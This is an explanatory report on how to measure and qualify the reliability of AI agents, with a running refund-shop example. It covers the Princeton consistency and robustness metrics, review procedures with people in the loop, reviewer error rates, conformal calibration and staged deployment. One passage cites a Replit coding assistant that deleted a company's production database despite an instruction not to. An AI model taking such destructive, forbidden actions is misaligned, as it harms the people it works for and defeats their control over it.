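Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. They also used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors in their answer keys. Within each benchmark, every model used the same scaffold.

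They varied four things:

- **Repetition.** Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words.
- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
- **Tool faults.** Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
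- **Data formats.** A field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber", and "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".

From these runs, they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, use them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, format changes and paraphrases |
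| Predictability | The calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency has this formula, where *T* is the number of tasks and *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeeded:

> outcome consistency = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

With five runs, a task gets a consistency score of 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two, so an agent that always fails scores 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint used a different formula, which accidentally gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. The preprint's consistency figures therefore aren't comparable with the final ones.

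Each robustness score is a ratio:

> robustness = accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, up to a maximum of 1

If paraphrasing lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 68%, for example, its robustness to paraphrase is 0.85.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic harm.

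### Results by dimension

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. On Princeton University's dashboard, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, averages 16.7% accuracy and 0.69 reliability across both benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, averages 80.0% and 0.85.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring scale, because a weak agent can score well on consistency by failing every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash closes about three quarters of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and a perfect score, and about half of the corresponding gap in reliability. So reliability improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

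Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google gives separate results for four models, which show where the gains came from:

| GAIA / τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% / 71.8% | 76.2% / 82.1% | 46.7% / 59.0% | 79.2% / 80.8% |
| Overall reliability | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.86 |
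| Robustness to tool faults | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.92 |
| Calibration error | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 0.52 |

**Consistency** remained low for many models. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of only 0.60 on GAIA, which is what an agent would score if three in eight tasks had the same result on every run and the rest split four to one. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. In Princeton HAL's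 results for GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, tied with three others for the highest outcome consistency (0.84).

Robustness depended on the kind of change. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to tool faults, but scores for robustness to paraphrasing ranged from 0.66 to 1. On τ-bench, paraphrasing lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 82% to about 69%, which gives a score of 0.84. Paraphrasing generally hurt accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers think this is because an airline request leads to only a few possible tool calls, so a slight misreading often does no harm, while on GAIA it can lead to a completely different web search.

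**Predictability** improved mainly in calibration, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Google's two newer models were exceptions on τ-bench, with a slightly or clearly lower AUROC than their predecessors.

**Safety** also improved, with recent models breaking fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is what the shop is worried about. GPT-4o judged the violations, and language-model judges make errors.

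In November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models as the paper. It had no results for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't known whether they are also sensitive to paraphrase.

### How demanding the changes were

The result for tool faults is weaker evidence than it looks. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software injects faults into 20% of calls but also retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a run with ten tool calls, the agent has only about a 19% chance of seeing any fault.

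Most of these faults are also easy to notice, because nine in ten are timeouts, error messages or refused connections. Incomplete, malformed or empty data would reach the agent in only about one call in 500, but an agent could more easily mistake an empty result than an error message for proof that an order doesn't exist.

Some of the paraphrases may have changed the task. One of the paper's example tasks is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase, "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris", gives away the first two steps. Other paraphrases may have left out something the agent needed. The only filtering the paper describes removes leftover formatting and texts shorter than ten characters.

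Faulty paraphrases could lower every model's score, but they can't easily explain the differences between models, because all the models received the same paraphrases. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 92% of its accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 79%. But with 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points, so a few tasks could account for the difference.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have given warning of real accidents. A coding assistant from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a company's production database despite an instruction not to. Testers could have reworded that instruction and included it in different tasks to see whether the assistant still obeyed it. The argument is plausible, but it is easy to identify the right test once an accident has happened.

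### Repetition, wording and faults together

The Princeton study changed one thing at a time, but a real customer may write a confusing message on a day when the payment service is slow. Gupta combined such changes in 1,280 runs of 20 short tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta presents the results as a reliability surface, R(*k*, ε, λ), which is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed when the wording changes have strength ε and the tool faults have strength λ.

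The experiment used two runs per task, three levels of rewording, and faults in either none or about 17.5% of tool calls. It compared two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also has the agent review its failures.

With the original wording, the Gemini agents succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%). With the strongest rewording, which added irrelevant details and had the customer correct themselves partway through, they succeeded in 141 of 160 (88.1%). GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each of these figures combines runs with and without tool faults. For the 80 Gemini runs with both strong rewording and faults, the paper reports 84.0%, but no whole number of successes out of 80 gives that rate.

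Gupta also tested each type of fault separately:

| Fault | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 |
| Incomplete responses | 78 |
| A mixture of faults | 77 |
| Rate limits (the tool refuses calls that come too often) | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and describes agents that gave up instead of waiting and retrying. But rate limits and the mixture differ by only two runs, which could easily be chance. The evidence that ReAct copes better than Reflexion is similarly weak, with 72 successes against 69 in 80 strongly reworded runs each.

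No wrapper retried the calls, so the agents had to deal with these faults themselves. They recovered from 73 of the 99 faults that produced an error message. This test is harder than Princeton's, and the results suggest that agents can't yet be assumed to handle faults well. But twenty tasks and two old models are not enough to support Gupta's general advice to expect 70–80% in real use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

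Both studies leave out the most dangerous timeout for refunds, in which the payment tool pays the customer but times out before confirming the payment. If the agent then calls the tool again, the customer gets $80 for a $40 kettle. The studies' software simulates a timeout by returning an error instead of running the tool, so the agent can safely try again. The shop should test a timeout before the payment and one after it, and require exactly one refund in both cases. It can also give each refund a reference number and have the payment tool ignore a second call with the same number.

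Neither study reports results for changes that should alter the outcome, such as the earlier delivery date, so an agent that approved everything could look robust in either.

### Whether reliability is separate from capability

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to always be right would also be reliable. They argue that these measures are still needed because current models are far from that point, and because two models with the same accuracy can differ as the erratic and the consistent refund agent did.

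For outcome consistency, the strength of this reply depends on the agent's accuracy. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its consistency over many runs is at least (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so the owner learns something new by measuring it. At 99%, it is at least 0.96. An owner who has already shown that an agent meets the shop's requirement would learn little from this measure.

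High accuracy with one wording of a task doesn't guarantee robustness to other wordings. An agent could be right 99% of the time with one and 60% with another. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's core capability from the robustness of its execution, and reports that minor changes to a task can make an agent's whole strategy break down even though it has the knowledge it needs.

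Whether the shop needs a separate robustness score depends on how it measured the success rate. A random sample of real requests already contains slang, typos and muddled explanations in their usual proportions, so the success rate reflects how well the agent handles them. A benchmark with one tidy version of each task leaves them out, so the case for a separate score is strongest there. For the shop, perturbation tests are more useful for finding out why the agent fails and for testing conditions that the sample doesn't include, such as a payment outage or a new version of the database.

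The disagreement is also partly about what "reliability" means. Engineers define it much as the shop does, as the probability of success under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they don't mean to replace this definition. They think it can't yet be applied to general-purpose agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks the agent will face or under what conditions. A shop with one kind of work can specify all three, so it can measure reliability in the engineering sense and use the Princeton measures to investigate the failures.

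### Paths, weights and the choice of benchmarks

Varied paths can be harmless or even useful. It makes no difference whether the refund agent reads the policy before or after it looks up the order, and an agent that knows several ways to do a task may still finish when one of them fails. But varied paths make a process harder to audit, and some steps have to come in a fixed order, such as checking the customer's identity before paying. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out any measure that conflicts with their aims. For refunds, testing directly whether the agent checked identity before paying is more useful than scoring how similar two runs are.

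The overall score weights its components equally, which the researchers call a subjective choice. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected that the researchers give users no guidance on choosing other weights, and that related measures may count the same property twice. The weights can change which agent looks better. On GAIA, an owner choosing by overall reliability would pick an agent with 25.7% accuracy, which scores 0.82, over GPT-5.5, which has 62.8% accuracy and scores 0.79. Leaving out consistency reverses the order, with 0.83 for the first agent and 0.88 for GPT-5.5.

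The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, which the researchers acknowledge is a narrow base. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard has another example of a scaffold's effect. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, after a change of scaffold and the correction of a few grading errors. That result concerns accuracy, but consistency and robustness probably depend on the scaffold in some cases too.

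### What a ratio of accuracies can hide

A robustness score shows how much of its accuracy an agent keeps, so an agent with low accuracy can still score very well. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports a perfect 1.00 for robustness to paraphrasing on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 20.5%. The university's *GPT-5.2* page reports 0.87, with an accuracy of 60.3%. GPT-5.2 therefore still succeeds on about 53% of tasks after paraphrasing, more than twice Claude 3 Haiku's rate.

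The ratio can also hide failures that move from one task to another. Suppose the owner runs the refund agent twice on the same 100 requests, then once more on reworded versions, and compares each new set of results with the first:

| | Right both times | Right only the first time | Right only the second time | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording again | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Reworded | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

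The agent gets 80 requests right in every set, so its robustness to rewording is 80/80, a perfect 1. But 40 results changed after the rewording, compared with four when the agent retried the same wording. Nearly all of the changes are therefore due to the wording, and the 20 requests that went from right to wrong are the ones to investigate.

The repeat with the same wording is essential. The erratic agent, which has an 80% chance of success on every request, would get a different result on about 32 of 100 requests between any two runs. If 32 results also changed after a rewording, the owner would have no reason to blame the wording.

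## Qualifying the agent together with its human reviewers

The owner doesn't have to give the agent either every refund request or none. The shop can pay some refunds as soon as the agent has decided them and have an employee check the rest. The 99% requirement then applies to the agent, the rule that divides the requests and the reviewers together:

> system reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted work) + (share reviewed × success rate after review)

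Suppose the shop automatically accepts the 1,400 requests a month on which the agent is most confident, and the agent is right on 99.5% of them. Employees review the other 600, and 98% of those end correctly. That makes 7 + 12 = 19 errors in 2,000 requests, so 99.05% end correctly, which is just within the shop's limit.

Suppose also that the agent costs $0.20 per request, a review costs $3, and the agent alone would get 90% of the 600 right.

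| | Errors | System reliability | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 67 | 96.65% | $400 |
| Review of 600 requests | 19 | 99.05% | $2,200 |
| Review of all 2,000 | 40 | 98% | $6,400 |

The last row uses an assumed reviewer accuracy of 98% on every request. Reviewers would probably do better on easy requests, but a review is worth paying for only where a person improves on the agent's decision.

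### How READY works

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this reasoning into a test procedure, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY):

1. Define the work: the population of cases, the success criterion, the target reliability, the cost of a review and the kinds of review rule to consider.
2. Run the agent on every test case without human help. Record whether each run succeeded, along with whatever the rule will use to sort the runs, such as stated confidence.
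3. On the development cases, find the cheapest rule that meets the target. A rule might accept runs with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a person.
4. Freeze the rule.
5. Apply it to held-out cases. The system qualifies only if the lower bound on its reliability, at 95% confidence, reaches the target.

The third step takes little work if reviewers see only finished work, because the threshold then has no effect on the runs and the team can try hundreds of thresholds on the same saved results. If a reviewer can correct the agent partway through, each threshold produces different runs, so the team has to run or simulate the agent again for each one.

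### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure with 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the relevant blood tests, apply the clinical definition, answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and state its confidence.

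The researchers used 375 development cases to choose each system's threshold and another 375 cases to test it. The target was 76%, but they chose thresholds that reached 81% on the development cases to allow for chance variation. They assumed that human reviewers would correctly settle 90% of the cases they received.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
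| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% | 70.9% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% | 76.2% | 90% |
| Lower bound | 82.6% | 79.7% | 72.5% | 90% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differed by only one correct case on the development set, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to qualify. Its confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. On the held-out cases that the rule accepted, GPT-5.4 was right about 78% of the time, compared with 84% for Sonnet 5.

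GLM-5.2 did not qualify, although its estimate was above the target. So few of its cases went to review that even perfect reviewers would not have raised the lower bound to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and no threshold met the target on the development cases except one that sent every case to review.

Across all the systems and a range of targets, 95% of the rules chosen with the margin qualified on held-out cases, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

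The share of cases needing review at a single target is a noisy measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available to Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. The comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is more reliable because their order is the same at a target of 80% (41.6% against 59.2%).

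### What the study assumed about reviewers

No clinician reviewed any cases for this study, so the 90% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. With perfect reviewers, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would need almost the same amount of review, 25.6% and 27.2%. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, they would need 41.6% and 68.8%.

The assumption also rules out any reliability above 90%, because the accepted work was never more than 90% reliable either. The study therefore demonstrates a method but offers little evidence about work that needs 99% reliability. A constant rate is also doubtful, because the rule is designed to send reviewers the harder cases.

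A more useful figure is the lowest reviewer success rate at which a frozen rule still qualifies. It was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, and a hospital could compare its own clinicians' success rate with these numbers. The refund shop can calculate a similar figure. With seven errors among the accepted requests, it can allow at most 13 among the 600 reviewed, so reviewers must be right at least 97.8% of the time.

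Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so benefits if companies decide that benchmark scores aren't enough. They did report, against their expectations, that a cruder rule needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0%). That rule sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever the confidence. The shop could likewise sort requests by both kind and confidence.

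### Whether reviewers can reach 98%

If the agent's proposals are wrong on 60 of the 600 reviewed requests, reviewers have to catch 48 of the errors (80%) without spoiling any correct proposals. People often do much worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of scientific peer review in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. If the shop's reviewers caught a third of the agent's errors, the shop would make 47 errors a month.

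In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and remained confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. So telling refund reviewers to look up the delivery date and recalculate the amount is probably better than telling them to review the request carefully.

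A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Repeated approval requests can also wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns.

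These catch rates may not apply to an employee who knows the shop's policy well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. The owner can measure the real rate by mixing some proposals known to be wrong into the review queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer approves any of them, the owner can cancel them before the money moves.

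### How many test cases the refund system needs

By the zero-failure bound, the owner needs 598 accepted test cases without a failure to support the 99.5% figure at 95% confidence. Because the rule accepts 70% of requests, this takes about 855 requests in all. Supporting the 98% figure for reviewed requests takes another 149 cases without a failure. The same 855 requests would supply enough cases if employees actually reviewed the ones the rule doesn't accept.

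Even an agent that is right on 99.9% of accepted requests has only a 55% chance of handling 598 of them without a failure, so a longer test that allows some failures may be better.

Testing the whole system at once takes fewer cases. The owner draws requests at random, lets the rule and the reviewers handle them as usual, and grades only the final results. If 299 requests all end in correct results, they support the 99% claim without any assumption about the reviewers. But a system whose true reliability is 99.05% would pass this test only about 6% of the time, because it is barely better than the target.

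### When a review pays for itself

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of when checking is worthwhile. A minute of checking finds an error only if there is one, and the benefit is the difference between the cost of a missed error and the cost of fixing it in time. Checking therefore pays when the chance of an error is above this level:

> break-even error rate = average time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing a found one)

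If a refund error takes two minutes to find and three to fix, and missing one does as much harm as losing 103 minutes, the break-even error rate is 2/(103 − 3), or 2%. The shop should then review requests on which the agent is more than 2% likely to be wrong. It can use the agent's stated confidence to determine that likelihood only if the confidence is well calibrated.

In this model, a sensible reviewer checks less as the agent improves, so the work gets faster but the rate of missed errors stays the same. That rate falls only once the agent is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile.

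A reviewer who trusts the agent too much works faster and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing short financial briefs. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may react differently, but several of the regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when they were in a hurry or after a run of good results.

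### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets a confidence threshold that limits the average share of wrong runs accepted, however badly calibrated the agent's confidence is. Suppose the owner has 19 test runs in which the agent was wrong, and accepts a new run only if its confidence is higher than in all 19. If the next wrong run comes from the same population, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 by confidence. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest, so the rule accepts at most 5% of wrong runs on average. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 wrong runs.

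The guarantee limits the share of wrong runs that the shop accepts, which isn't the same as the share of accepted runs that are wrong. The shop would accept about three errors a month from an agent that makes 67, and 20 from one that makes 400. The guarantee doesn't limit how many correct runs go to review. If the agent was 100% confident in one of the 19 wrong runs, every request would go to a person.

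The 5% is an average over many possible sets of 19 runs. With any one set, there is about a 14% chance that the rule accepts more than 10% of wrong runs. The guarantee also does not hold for each kind of request separately, so the rule might stop every wrong gift-card refund but miss most wrong split payments. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) states the same limitation for a related method.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies the idea to repeated answers. The method samples a model's answer to the same question ten times, ranks the answers by frequency, and calculates how many of the top answers to keep so that a correct one is among them at least 90% of the time. If the model may never have produced a correct answer, the method adds a warning, which also satisfies the guarantee.

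For GPT-4.1 on school maths, the top answer alone was enough, as it was right an estimated 94.6% of the time, with a lower bound of 92.9%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the method had to include the second-ranked answer too. It attached the warning to 89% of questions, including every question on which all ten answers agreed, so the warning is of little help in choosing what to review. Despite the paper's title, the experiments used single questions, with no tools or multi-step tasks.

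All these guarantees assume that the test cases and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Mouzouni lists three ways this can fail: someone picks the test cases by hand, the agent changes after calibration, or an adversary chooses new cases after seeing the old ones. A refund shop could face all three failures, with the third coming from customers who learn which stories get a quick payment.

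When the cases change, the guarantee weakens by as much as the population has shifted. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which describes an email filter, measures the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new populations in the probability of any event. If that distance is 0.03 for the agent's wrong runs, the 5% limit rises to 8%, but the owner will rarely know the distance in advance.

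Drift can also make a threshold too cautious. In *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns the cost of running agents, a limit fitted to short conversations covered 98.8% of long ones instead of the intended 90%, so it rejected work needlessly. Adjusting the limit after each result brought coverage back to 90.0%.

But a correct long-run average can include a bad first week. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract requires that at all times, at most 5% of the answers it has released are wrong. The method keeps testing a set of thresholds on the hospital's own results and uses the most permissive one that the evidence supports. Its bound on the error rate holds at every moment if drift stays within limits, though it includes an allowance that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The method also needs a program that immediately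 checks every answer, and a shop with a program that could judge every refund would have little need for an agent. The guarantee covers only what that program checks.

### From test to use

Even a well-designed test misses some of what happens in real use, so the owner should hand work over to the agent in stages. Chatrath and colleagues do not include monitoring after deployment in their procedure.

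In a *shadow run*, the agent processes live requests in a copy of the database while employees make the real decisions. Someone then determines the correct decision wherever the two disagree, ideally without knowing which decision was the agent's, and also checks a sample of the cases where they agree. At 2,000 requests a month, the 855 requests for the test above would arrive in about 13 days. A shadow run works less well for long conversations, because the customer is replying to the employee. If the agent would have asked a different question, nobody knows how the customer would have answered.

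A *limited release* lets the agent pay real refunds for a small share of requests, such as a random tenth of those the rule accepts. This tests the live payment system and shows how customers react. If the owner limits the release to refunds under $50, which is sensible at first, the results apply only to refunds under $50.

After the full release, the shop should audit accepted requests at random. Complaints are a poor substitute because few customers report being paid too much. Suppose an employee decides 100 of the 1,400 accepted requests again each month, without seeing the agent's decision. If the audit finds no errors in one month, the shop can rule out only failure rates above 3%, or 41 errors a month. After six months without errors, it can rule out rates above 0.5%, as long as neither the agent nor the mix of requests has changed.

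The owner should also decide in advance what will end automatic acceptance, because failures are easy to explain away as they occur. One rule might be to return to full review after any payment to a stranger, or after three errors in a monthly audit of 100. If the agent is still right 99.5% of the time, the audit will cause a false alarm in about 1.4% of months. If its failure rate on accepted requests has risen to 5%, the audit will reveal this within a month 88% of the time. But it will reveal a rise to 2% only 32% of the time, so the owner should also look at the results of several months together. To follow the rule, the shop needs enough trained employees to take the work back.

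### Why a record under review is not the agent's record

When employees review an agent's work, the accuracy of the final results measures the agent and its reviewers together. If an agent handles 2,000 refunds a month and gets 95% right, it makes 100 errors. If reviewers catch 80 of them, 99% of the final refunds are correct. An owner who stopped paying for reviews after a year of such results would see errors rise from 20 to 100 a month.

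Counting the reviewers' corrections doesn't fully solve this. If reviewers correct the agent on 80 of 2,000 requests, it appears to be right 96% of the time, because the 20 errors they missed are counted as successes. The shop has to save the agent's original proposals and compare a random sample of them with someone's independent decisions on the same requests.

The same problem affects calibration. *ConformalGuard* notes that cases confirmed by automatic clearance, analysts or customers aren't a random sample, and that each source introduces its own bias.

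### How serious the errors are

A success rate ignores what each error costs. Consider two agents that each handle 2,000 requests a month:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors costing $10 | 18 | 30 |
| Errors costing $400 | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate | 99% | 98.5% |
| Total cost of errors | $980 | $300 |
| Average cost in the worst 1% of requests | $49 | $10 |

Only agent A meets the shop's requirement, but its errors cost more than three times as much as agent B's. The last row is *conditional value at risk*, one of the measures Chatrath and colleagues suggest for setting a separate limit on severe losses. They also suggest directly limiting the probability of a particular severe event, which would suit payments to strangers.

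Such limits need a lot of data, because the worst 1% of a 375-case test is only about four cases. If there are too few cases for a precise bound, the researchers recommend reporting insufficient evidence rather than relaxing the limit.

The review rule can also take the refund amount into account. Suppose a review costs $3, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and an error loses the whole refund. Reviewing a $400 refund with a 1% chance of error prevents an average loss of $3.20, while reviewing a $20 refund with a 5% chance of error prevents an average loss of only $0.80. Only the $400 refund is worth reviewing, even though the agent is more confident about it. A rule based only on cost may let through too many small errors, so the owner still has to check it against the 99% requirement.

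### How firms decide now

Most firms that use agents seem to rely on people to evaluate them and intervene. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

In August 2026, VentureBeat asked 140 people whether agents could change live software without human approval after passing automated checks (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

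A change of that size in one month calls for caution because both surveys used self-selected readers and panel members, and the respondents were different each time. The August group also contained more final decision-makers, although the share fell among them too, from 88% to 61%.

Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported that in the past 12 months at least one agent or language-model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure doesn't measure how often such tests miss problems, because a firm with one failure in 50 releases counts the same as a firm whose only agent failed.
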